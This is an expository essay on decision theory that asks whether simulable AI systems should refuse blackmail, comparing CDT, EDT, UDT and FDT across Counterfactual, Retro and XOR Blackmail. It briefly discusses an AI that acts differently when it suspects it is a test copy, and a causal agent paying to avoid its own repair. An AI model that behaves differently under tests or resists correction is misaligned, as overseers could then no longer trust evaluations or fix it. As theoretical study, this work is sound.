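# Whether AI systems that others can simulate should be built to resist blackmail and threats

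## What does it mean to threaten an agent that can be simulated?

A threat is an attempt to get something from someone by arranging for harm to follow if they refuse. Whether a threat is worth making depends on how the target will respond, which people mostly have to guess about each other. But an AI system is a program, so someone with a copy may be able to find out how it would respond before deciding whether to threaten it. Several writers on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, argue that such an AI does better if it refuses to give in, because a blackmailer who can foresee the refusal has no reason to make the threat.

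### The Counterfactual Blackmail problem

The argument is easiest to follow in a case that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the Counterfactual Blackmail problem. An AI trades on the stock market and has become rich. A researcher gets hold of its source code. She has a name for honesty and for predicting how AI systems behave in simple situations, and Soares and Fallenstein stipulate, to keep things simple, that with the code in hand she never predicts wrongly. She has also written a computer virus that can crash the market. Events run in this order:

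1. The researcher works out from the code what the AI would do if it learned that the virus was loose and that she wanted money.
2. She releases the virus or keeps it back. She is very averse to risk and releases it only if she is quite sure of payment.
3. If she releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day. She sends the AI proof of the release and asks for $100 million.
4. If the AI wires the money within 24 hours, the virus never activates. If it does not, the market crashes and each of them loses at least $150 million.

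| What the AI would do | What the researcher does | Result for the AI | Result for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Refuse | Keeps the virus back | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Releases the virus by mistake | −$150 million | −$150 million |

If the AI would pay, the researcher learns this from its code, releases the virus and collects the money. If the AI would refuse even after the virus was out, she learns that too. Releasing it would then cost her $150 million and bring in nothing, so she doesn't, and the AI keeps its money. Because her predictions never fail, she never releases the virus on an AI that would refuse, yet an AI that pays does so to avoid that outcome.

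The researcher's caution matters less here than it might seem. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would gain 100 if the AI paid and lose 150 if it did not, so she would release the virus only if she thought the chance of payment was above 60 per cent. A risk-averse researcher would require a higher chance.

The researcher is the *threatener* and the AI is the *target*. The *demand* (D) is what the target must hand over, here $100 million. The *loss* (L) is what the target suffers if it refuses and the threat takes effect, here $150 million or more. A target that compares only D and L once the threat has arrived will give in whenever D is smaller. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a variant, Mechanical Blackmail, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She can start a program that will publish it, at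 a cost of $1,000,000 to each, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Refusing looks reckless in this case because D is a thousandth of L.

In most threats, unlike these, the threatener decides whether to follow through after the target has responded. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. If the two will never deal with each other again, pressing the button after Bob refuses gains her nothing, so Bob has some reason to think she is bluffing. The AI in Counterfactual Blackmail has no such reason, because the virus activates unless the money arrives, without anyone having to decide to carry out the threat. That makes it a hard case in which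 to defend refusal, as Soares and Fallenstein do.

### Acts, policies and precommitment

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in response to each thing it might observe. The AI may observe a demand or no demand, and the policies worth comparing are to pay if a demand comes or to refuse. An AI with the second policy, called a *refusal policy*, keeps to it even after someone has made the threat.

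Refusing is the better policy, with a payoff of 0 against −100 for paying. But once the AI has received the message, paying is the better act, with a payoff of −100 against −150 for refusing. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the policy affects whether the blackmailer sends the message, while the act appears to affect only what happens afterwards. Much of the dispute about blackmail is over which calculation a rational agent should follow.

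Soares and Fallenstein favour choosing policies over choosing act by act, for a general reason. An agent that chooses among policies gives nothing up, because it can always pick the policy that reacts to each observation as an act-by-act chooser would, while an act-by-act chooser cannot always imitate an agent that chooses policies. This seems right if one scores agents from before the message arrives. A critic who scores them from the moment it arrives will say that refusing left the agent $50 million worse off.

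*Precommitment*, which means binding one's later self to an action before the situation arises, lets an agent get the benefit of a policy without settling that dispute. An AI that expected the demand, and knew that it would otherwise pay, would gain by rewriting itself to refuse, as long as the rewrite cost less than $100 million. It has to do this before the researcher takes the code. If she already has the original version, the AI faces what Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, where some agents find it much harder to see the case for rewriting.

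### What three decision theories look at when the demand arrives

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. By the time the demand arrives, the virus has already been released, and paying cannot undo that. The agent can lose $100 million by paying or $150 million by refusing, so a CDT agent pays. Yet Soares and Fallenstein point out that a designer who reasoned causally before the researcher had seen any code would build an AI that refuses.

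Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. An EDT agent also pays. Agents that refuse tend not to receive demands, but this agent has already received one, so news that it paid would mean a loss of $100 million, while news that it refused would mean a crash.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the researcher's forecast. When it receives the demand, it compares a world where its procedure pays and the virus is released with a world where its procedure refuses and the virus is never released, so it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same split between the theories in Mechanical Blackmail, and they add that CDT and EDT agents would both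 pay for a binding precommitment to refuse.

### Three ways to foresee a choice

All of this needs a *predictor*, meaning anyone who can form a reliable forecast of what an agent will do, by whatever means.

*Simulation* means predicting what an agent will do by running a copy of it. The researcher runs the copy on her own machine, feeds it a forged message about the virus and sees whether it tries to send the money. She can repeat the test as often as she likes because, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, one can run many copies of an AI and erase its memory. The test is informative only if the copy carries out the same computation as the original. For a large language model, they say, this includes using the same architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.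 The copy must also be unable to tell the test from reality, or it could refuse in tests and pay when the threat is real. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can be a problem.

If the test is good enough, an AI that reads the message cannot be sure whether it is the original or the copy. The copy loses nothing by refusing, and its refusal prevents the threat. Soares and Fallenstein make the related point that an AI that chooses by policy behaves, in a sense, as though it could not tell a real virus from the blackmailer's prediction of one.

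The researcher can also reason about the code without running it. In the simplest case, she looks for a mathematical proof that the program will pay if it receives the message. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs, up to a fixed length, about what their opponents will do. If the proof system yields only true statements, a proof of payment guarantees that the program will pay. Failing to find a proof is much less conclusive, because the shortest one may be too long for the search, though a very cautious researcher would presumably still not send the message.

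Duclaux and colleagues treat simulation and proof as closely related, since a completed run proves what the program does. The two methods differ when each side tries to predict the other. An AI that simulates a blackmailing program that simulates the AI may never reach an answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that avoid this by acting, with some small probability, without simulating anyone, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a search for proofs can take less computation than mutual simulation if it first tries the hypotheses that would collapse such loops. Counterfactual Blackmail mostly avoids the problem because only the researcher has to predict anything.

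A threatener can judge a target by its past behaviour without access to its workings, by looking at whether it has paid before and what it has said publicly about paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the United States' public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Anyone who announces such a policy would lose credibility by giving in, which makes the announcement easier to believe. A record of past behaviour is still weaker evidence than a copy of the agent, because the target may never have faced anything like a demand for $100 million and may have changed since the record was made.

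Reputation also gives an agent a reason to refuse, which is easily confused with the one Soares and Fallenstein have in mind. If paying today encourages other people to make threats tomorrow, the agent loses more than D by giving in, possibly much more. A CDT agent can take that into account because future threats are effects of what it does now. Counterfactual Blackmail excludes later threats, so the AI gains from being a refuser only because this one researcher, having read the code, does not start the blackmail.

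Because nobody has a person's source code, someone blackmailing a human has to rely on the victim's record, on what the blackmailer knows of people in general and on how the victim seems at the time. All of these methods can also be used on programs. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems differ from people because source code determines an AI's behaviour, so others can in some cases predict it reliably by inspecting the code or running a copy.

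Even a program can be hard to predict. Prediction takes effort, and the program may use a source of randomness that its predictor cannot foresee. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move at random a third of the time. A predictor who can foresee the random numbers wins every game, but one who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage. Predictors also often have only partial access to the program. Duclaux and colleagues mention outsiders who can query a deployed model without seeing its weights, and agents that know little more about each other than that they share a model family or company. Querying the model comes close to running a copy, at least if the outsider can make the demand look real. Knowing only the family allows a rougher guess, based on how related models behave.

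### Whether it hurts to be predictable

Whether an agent is at the mercy of others who can read its choices depends on the game, as Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) show in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their model, one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's choice in advance, and then makes the best reply to it. If simulation is subsidised, so that the simulator always uses it, the simulated player in effect moves first, by committing to a choice that the simulator then responds to.

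One of their small games closely resembles blackmail. The column player has one option that is better for him whatever the row player does. Without simulation he takes it, and the payoffs are 2 for the row player and 1 for him. If the row player always simulates him first to learn his choice, he does better to settle on his other option. Her best reply then gives him 2 and her 1, half of what she got without simulation. Similarly, an AI that refuses to pay leaves the researcher worse off for being able to simulate it. The same AI would have paid the researcher $100 million if it had decided only after the virus was out.

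This result assumes that the simulator always makes her best reply and so never carries out a threat that would leave her worse off. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the opposite possibility, that if both sides' code is visible, the threatener might verifiably commit to following through, and the target might foresee this and give in. The simple argument for refusal depends on the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail making no such commitment and instead adapting to what she finds when she looks at the AI.

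Designers still have to decide whether an AI that others can simulate should be built to refuse threats, given that real predictors make mistakes and real threateners may commit themselves first. The answer may not hold for humans, because the people who threaten them cannot run a copy of them to see what they would do.

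## Why would a causal reasoner pay a blackmailer who has its original code?

A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, but it can see the problem coming and would pay to bind itself to refuse. An AI that can rewrite its own code might therefore seem likely to remove the weakness without help. Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show that an AI that starts out with CDT will leave part of the weakness in place. The virus, the sums of money and the risk-averse researcher are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the AI gets a chance to change itself after the researcher has its code:

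1. The researcher obtains the AI's original source code.
2. The AI, which knows the situation, has an opportunity to modify itself. It could install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands.
3. The researcher predicts from the original code whether the AI will pay. She knows about step 2, so she has to work out whether an AI that started with this code would install the patch.
4. If she is confident of payment, she releases the virus and demands $100 million. Otherwise she keeps the virus back.

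The AI would benefit from installing the patch, because the researcher would see from the original code that it would patch itself and then refuse to pay, so she would not blackmail it. A CDT agent still rejects the patch and pays.

### Why the patch looks worthless

If the researcher has not yet stolen the code and will take whatever version is running, a CDT agent would pay almost $100 million to install the patch first, because the researcher would then read the patched code.

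Once she has the code, nothing the AI does to itself can alter the copy on her computer. A CDT agent therefore treats the copy's choice at step 2 as a fact that it may not know but cannot change. It then compares its own options, with results in millions of dollars:

| What the copy would do at step 2 | The AI installs the patch | The AI stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | 0 | 0 |
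| Stay as it is | −150 | −100 |

If the copy would install the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus, so the AI's own choice makes no difference. If the copy would not install it, she releases the virus, and a patched AI refuses and loses $150 million when it could have paid $100 million. By this reasoning, the patch never helps and may cost the AI $50 million.

If *p* is the AI's probability that the copy stays as it is, the AI expects to lose $150*p* million with the patch and $100*p* million without it, so it would pay anything less than $50*p* million to avoid the patch. This explains a strange footnote in which Soares and Fallenstein write that such an agent might pay $49 million to prevent its own repair. They take *p* to be 1, which puts the limit at $50 million. An agent that thought the copy equally likely to change or stay the same would pay up to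 about $25 million.

An agent can consistently believe that *p* is 1. If it is sure that the copy will turn the patch down, it turns the patch down too, which makes it right about the copy. The demand then arrives as expected, and the agent pays without seeing any evidence that it made a mistake.

The mistake, if there is one, is treating all four results in the table as possible. The AI and the copy have the same code and face the same choice, so either both install the patch or neither does. The loss of $150 million cannot happen, because it requires a patched AI to meet a researcher whose copy is unpatched. That leaves a result of 0 if both install the patch and a loss of $100 million if neither does. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent that compares only these two results. This takes logical counterfactuals, meaning suppositions that a fixed algorithm gives a different output from the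 one it in fact gives. A CDT agent considers only what its choice causes, and the AI's choice does not cause the copy's.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would turn the patch down even before the theft if it knew that the researcher was going to get hold of the original version, perhaps from an archive she has yet to break into. Patching the running system would not change the archived copy. The agent's choice depends on which version she will read, and if she will read the original, no change the agent makes now can affect what she sees.

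All of this assumes that the AI knows it is the original. If the researcher predicts by simulation, the AI making the choice might be the copy, and then installing the patch would cause her to withhold the virus. Suppose the AI cares about the original's money even if it is the copy, and expects the other one to reject the patch. Installing the patch then gains $100 million if it is the copy and loses $50 million if it is the original. A CDT agent would install the patch if it thought it had more than a one in three chance of being the copy.

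This way out does not always work. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers someone who may be a predictor's simulation and, if so, will presumably stop existing soon after deciding, whatever they choose. Someone who cares only about their own fate should then decide as if they were real, because the choice makes no difference to them if they are simulated. An AI with such preferences would still turn down the patch. And if the researcher works out the answer from the code without running it, there is no simulated AI that the original could mistake itself for.

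### A Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Soares and Fallenstein show the same failure without any blackmail, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A CDT agent is going to play against a copy of itself:

1. The agent has an opportunity to modify itself.
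2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and its copy each have an opportunity to modify themselves.
4. The two play the game.

At step 1, the agent can see that the copy will inherit any change it makes. If it keeps using CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it makes the change.

Suppose the agent missed that opportunity. At step 3 it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The agent therefore leaves itself unchanged, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

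The agent has the same preferences at step 3 as it did at step 1, so they cannot explain why it now chooses differently. Soares and Fallenstein introduce the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted otherwise. A CDT agent's optimization target changes over time because the agent loses the ability to influence some things. At any moment, it has a reason to prevent this change by binding its later selves to whatever is best given what it can influence now.

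An agent that changes itself this way will correctly handle any prediction based on its new code, but it will still mishandle predictions based on anything older. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher makes her prediction after the AI has had its chance to change, but she bases it on the AI's original code.

Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the successor that a CDT agent would build. Its example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one or both of two boxes. One always holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A CDT agent takes both because its choice can no longer affect their contents. Its successor takes only the box that may hold $1 million if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked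 out from that what the successor would do. Any further agents that the successor creates make the same distinction between predictions based on the original agent and predictions based on later code. By the same reasoning, they would refuse a blackmailer who had read their own code but pay one who relied on the original agent's code, however many times they rewrote themselves.

One defence of standard decision theory is that a bad result should not count against a theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence because it amounts to saying that the agent would have been fine in some other situation. He also shows that it would not rescue CDT. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself throughout its life still cannot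 affect that prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Retro Blackmail is much the same, with the original code in place of the early prediction. The AI can bind itself but might pay $49 million not to.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce, who both defend CDT, accept inconsistent choices at different times as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that a good theory of choice would tell an agent to keep using. An AI's designer may not need to take a side, because the AI loses $100 million whether or not its choice was rational.

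### What designers can leave to the AI

Soares and Fallenstein bring up these cases to answer an objection to their research, which is that programmers need not work out decision theory first because a capable AI would have every reason to improve the way it makes decisions. They grant that a CDT agent would make many improvements. But it would fix only what it considers a fault, and it doesn't consider paying a blackmailer who has its original code to be one. Greater intelligence would let it make the same faulty comparison more accurately.

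They also admit that no real system could follow CDT exactly, since it would need complete knowledge of the world and would have to evaluate every possible action. But they worry that practical systems that approximate causal reasoning would also approximate this behaviour. They think switching to EDT would not solve the problem, because EDT is similarly unstable when an agent can modify itself.

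How serious this weakness is depends on how precisely the AI can write its patch. Suppose the only available patch makes it refuse everyone, and it expects two demands, one from a researcher who will read its current code and one from a researcher who already has the original. The AI estimates that the patch would save $100 million on the first demand and cost at most $50 million on the second. A CDT agent would install the patch, and the second researcher would foresee this and leave the AI alone. The weakness remains if the agent can easily make an exception for people who have its old code. A capable agent probably could, so it would be unwise to rely on the patch being crude.

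Unlike the AI, designers act before the original code exists, so even designers who reason causally would build an AI that refuses to pay.

If the designers patch the AI after the theft, the patch helps only if the researcher finds out about it before she releases the virus. She cannot learn about it from the stolen code, which shows only what changes the AI would make to itself. She may therefore release the virus expecting payment, and the patched AI would refuse and lose $150 million.

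### Acting as an earlier self would have chosen

An obvious reply is that an agent need not have bound itself in the past so long as it now acts as if it had. *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, turns this idea into a rule, provisionally called Nameless Decision Theory, that an agent should always make the decision a CDT agent would have wished it had precommitted to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly for FDT that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the foresight and resources that real precommitments require.

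In the first version of the rule, the imagined earlier self knows that it will end up in the present situation. One participant objected that an agent facing a blackmail demand would then act as though it had committed itself to paying, because an earlier self that was certain to receive the demand would gain nothing by refusing. The proposer changed the rule so that the earlier self only considers the situation possible, and allows for how its commitment affects the likelihood of that situation.

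That solves Counterfactual Blackmail, but in Retro Blackmail the choice still depends on when the imagined commitment takes place. A causal reasoner would want to commit to refusing before the original code exists, but at any later time it would want to remain free to pay. The proposer's answer was to follow the earliest commitment, even if that means imagining one made before the universe began.

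With this amendment, the rule gives the right answer in Retro Blackmail. A commitment made before the original code existed could have shaped that code, and the researcher would have seen from reading it that the agent would refuse to pay. But even the agent's earliest self exists too late to make that commitment, because the agent and its original code come into existence together. From then on, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by committing to refuse people who have that code, so the commitment has to come earlier, when only a designer could make it.

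Meacham had already put forward a more exact rule of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. The agent considers complete strategies, each of which settles what to do in every decision it could face, and follows the one with the highest value of

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) · *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* runs over the ways the world might be, *iu*(*w*) is the value the agent initially places on *w*, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is its initial probability for *w* on the supposition that it follows strategy *S*. Meacham thinks relying on whatever beliefs the agent happened to have first would be arbitrary. He prefers to read *ic* as the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence.

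Evaluating strategies from the beginning may still not be enough to make an agent refuse to pay, because the supposition in the formula can be evidential or causal. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a version of CDT that chooses among policies still pays in Retro Blackmail. The causal version of Meacham's rule presumably would too, unless following a strategy now somehow counts as causing what the old code does.

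A pure CDT agent would not adopt the LessWrong rule, as the proposer concedes. Adopting it is a self-modification with the same payoffs as the patch. The agent would start refusing to pay, but as far as it can tell, the researcher's copy would still pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) divides the step into two changes. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose the rule behind its decision instead of the decision, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. A CDT agent that expects to face someone who has its original code has no reason to make either change for that encounter.

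The proposer responds that people are not pure CDT agents, so they can adopt the rule and profit from it. That may be true, but it doesn't help a designer whose AI began with CDT. The proposer adds that an agent that somehow converted from CDT would choose correctly even if the researcher had its old code. Whether it would also keep its money depends on what converted it. If the cause was in the original code, the researcher would have foreseen the refusal, but if it came from outside, the agent would be in the same position as an AI that its designers patched too late.

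One participant in the discussion replied that the rule works only where the connection between two agents goes back to an earlier common cause. He imagined two alien species that each build an AI soon after the universe begins, too far apart to have affected each other. The AIs expand, meet in the middle and have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they reason alike, their choices may match, yet neither could have influenced the other by making a commitment earlier. The rule's proposer thought that the AIs should defect in that case, unless they had checked that their code was identical. The example counts against the rule as a general theory, but it doesn't apply to Retro Blackmail, where the copy and the AI both come from the original code.

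Another objection from the same discussion is more relevant to blackmail. An agent's past commitments would have depended on what it knew at the time, and one participant argued that an agent that knew nothing would commit to acting as an impartial altruist. Such an agent would not know whether it was going to be the AI or the researcher. Paying moves $100 million from one to the other and destroys nothing, so the agent would have little reason to commit to refusing unless it disliked risk. The useful commitment comes from someone who knows whose money is at risk and acts before the original code exists. A designer can do this, but a CDT agent cannot because it comes into existence with its code.

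## Which decision rules refuse, and how do they reach that answer?

An agent can refuse without having committed itself beforehand if its decision rule differs from CDT in two ways. The agent must choose a whole policy before taking the demand into account, and when it considers giving a different answer, it must suppose that every run or prediction of its algorithm gives that answer too. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has both features. A UDT agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. FDT also has both features, in a slightly different form.

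### Choosing the policy first

When a CDT or EDT agent learns that the virus is out, it discards the possibilities in which the virus is not out and picks the act that does best in those that remain. An agent that selects policies instead evaluates each policy as if it had not yet received any message, picks the best one, and then follows what that policy prescribes for the message it has received. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing is the better policy, so the agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing policies this way.

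Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent must set aside its knowledge that the virus is out in order to succeed, though this may seem perverse. The researcher forecasts what the AI would do if it knew that the virus was out, so an AI that pays because it has this knowledge is the kind she is looking for.

The agent can still reason causally while it does this, because its policy is part of the code that the researcher will read and so has a causal effect on her decision. But in Retro Blackmail, no policy the agent selects can cause its original code to behave differently. A causal reasoner therefore prefers a policy of paying unless it is certain that the original code leads to refusal, for the same reason that it rejects the patch.

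### Giving every copy the same answer

The second change is to what the agent supposes when it considers refusing. A CDT agent holds the output of the researcher's copy fixed, while a UDT agent supposes that its algorithm gives a different output everywhere it runs. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. In Retro Blackmail, the idea implies that the AI and the researcher's copy must give the same output, so the AI refuses.

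Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both are working properly, it would be strange to ask what would happen if one showed 7336 and the other showed something else. They say that the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function, because both calculators compute it. This is narrower than correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, it does not follow that buying a green one in Paris would have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

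Soares and Fallenstein also give a formal version, called proof-based UDT, and apply it to Retro Blackmail. To keep the example short, they leave out the AI's opportunity to modify itself. The procedure has a description of the AI's algorithm and of its environment, and it looks for mathematical proofs about how they are connected:

1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, in millions of dollars: 0, −100 and −150.
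2. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that if the algorithm pays, the outcome is 0. It finds none, because an algorithm that pays gets blackmailed.
3. It looks for a proof that if the algorithm refuses, the outcome is 0. There is one, because the researcher's copy would refuse too and she would keep the virus back.
4. It selects refusal and stops.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to specify where the copies are, because any proof that refusal leads to 0 must show that the program on the researcher's machine gives the same output as the AI. The procedure defines the best policy, but nobody could run it, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, and no computer can determine that in every case.

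### What each agent compares on reading the letter

The three theories are easiest to compare in Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and the loss is $1,000,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and starts her program only if she foresees payment. Suppose the letter has arrived. Each theory recommends the act *a* with the highest expected value, but Yudkowsky and Soares define that value differently for each:

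- EDT: E(*V* | *Obs* = *x*, *Act* = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *V* is how well things turn out for the agent, and *x* is what it has observed, in this case the letter. The bar means "given that". The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and updates only what depends on it. *P* is the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph of which variables depend on which.

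A CDT agent takes the letter as given and compares its options. The program is running whatever the agent does, so the agent can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, and it pays. The $1,000,000 loss could never occur, because a perfect predictor would not have threatened an agent that refuses.

An EDT agent that has received the letter judges each act by what it would be evidence of. Paying means losing $1,000. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, refusing has no defined value, because an agent that has received the letter is certain to pay, and probabilities conditional on an event with zero probability are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that an EDT agent ignores such acts, so it pays. If there is any chance that the blackmailer has made a mistake, refusing is evidence of a $1,000,000 loss, and the agent still pays.

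In FDT's formula, the letter is an input to the decision procedure and no longer a fact that the agent holds fixed. The agent chooses what its procedure does on reading such a letter and assumes that the blackmailer's forecast changes to match. If the procedure pays, she foresees this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the procedure refuses, she foresees that and does nothing, and the agent loses nothing, so it refuses. With a perfect predictor, the agent would refuse a demand of any size, even a single dollar. If the predictor can make mistakes, the decision depends on how D compares with L.

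This version of FDT evaluates one act at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that evaluates whole policies, but as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some problems with several agents. Neither version treats the letter's arrival as fixed, which lets the agent refuse.

As a result, the agent judges refusal by a situation in which it never refuses anything, because no letter comes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that draws on his referee report on the FDT paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to describing this situation as what would happen if the agent refused, since in ordinary English it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. He recommends saying instead that the agent supposes that its theory recommends refusal and considers what would then be the case. This is a point about wording, but it shows how far FDT is from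 the usual practice of judging an act by what follows it.

### A letter that only EDT agents pay

CDT and EDT agents behave alike in all the cases so far, but they respond differently to a letter that contains no threat. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do if she received a letter that asks for $1,000 and explains when he sends it. He sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The predictor cannot affect whether the house has termites.

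An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter has come, paying means the house is sound and refusing means it is infested, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on the termites.

FDT agents refuse too. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT against both rivals, gives the calculation. If *t* is the probability of termites, which does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, paying is worth −1,001,000*t* − 1,000(1 − *t*) and refusing is worth −1,000,000*t*, so refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *t* is. This slightly overstates the cost of paying if the predictor is perfect, because someone who would pay never gets a letter when the house is infested. The advantage of refusing is then $1,000(1 − *t*), which is positive unless termites are certain.

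CDT and FDT agents refuse for quite different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking each agent, once it has the letter and termites, what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent answers that it would still have had the letter and the termites and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent answers that it would have had termites but no letter. A CDT agent's refusal here therefore doesn't show that it can resist a real threat. It refuses because paying gains it nothing, whereas in Mechanical Blackmail paying does stop the program.

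Soares and Fallenstein's original version, which they call Evidential Blackmail, shows how expensive EDT can be. Their stock-trading AI puts the chance of a scandal at one of its companies at 0.4 per cent, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal follows the same rule in deciding whether to send a message, and asks for $100 million. An AI that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million 99.6 per cent of the time. Including losses from scandals, it loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses.

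The table shows how each agent responds once the message has arrived. It assumes a perfect predictor, an agent that is sure it is not a copy, and, in Retro Blackmail, no chance to install a patch.

| Decision rule | Counterfactual and Mechanical Blackmail | Retro Blackmail | XOR and Evidential Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| CDT, choosing policies | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
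| EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| EDT, choosing policies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| UDT and FDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

EDT does well once the agent chooses whichever policy looked best before the message arrived. It needs no other change, because an EDT agent already treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy would choose. Its difficulties with probabilities, discussed further below, complicate what might otherwise be a simpler alternative to UDT.

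### An agent that may be the copy

A third route to refusal requires neither of the two changes. If the researcher predicts by simulation, an AI that might be the simulated copy has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because the copy's refusal stops the threat. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Andrew Critch in 2017 suggested that similar reasoning could lead a causal reasoner to take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

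Suppose a CDT agent reads the $100 million demand and expects its other instance to pay. Refusing saves $100 million if the agent is the copy and costs an extra $50 million if it is the real AI. As with the patch, it therefore refuses if its chance *c* of being the copy is more than 1/3. If the agent knows that the researcher runs one test before sending a real demand, it might reasonably put *c* at 1/2, since two instances read the message and neither can tell which one it is. It would then refuse on purely causal grounds.

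Refusal becomes still more attractive if the agent expects its other instance to refuse. A copy that pays would then cause a crash, so a copy that refuses saves $150 million instead of $100 million, and the threshold for *c* falls to 1/4. If both instances would refuse, no real demand ever goes out, and only the copy reads a demand. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has good reason to think it is in a test.

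A CDT agent that expects its other instance to pay will refuse only if *c* exceeds (L − D)/L, so the argument is much weaker against small demands. In Mechanical Blackmail the threshold is 0.999. An agent that thought it was equally likely to be any of the readers would have to believe that the blackmailer ran at least 1,000 tests and that a single refusal would deter her. If the agent expects its other instance to refuse, the threshold drops to just under 1/2. After a single test, then, a CDT agent might pay or refuse depending on what it expected at the start, while an FDT agent refuses either way.

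As with the patch, the argument works only if the threatener actually runs a copy of the agent, the copy cannot tell that it is in a test, and the copy cares about the real agent's money. An AI whose goal is to protect its owner's account would meet the last condition more easily than one that wanted money of its own, because the copy and the real agent would both want to protect the same account.

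This kind of uncertainty doesn't help two copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when each plays for its own winnings, because neither can improve its own payoff by cooperating, whichever copy it is. The uncertainty can keep a CDT agent from paying some blackmailers, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the agent's reasoning.

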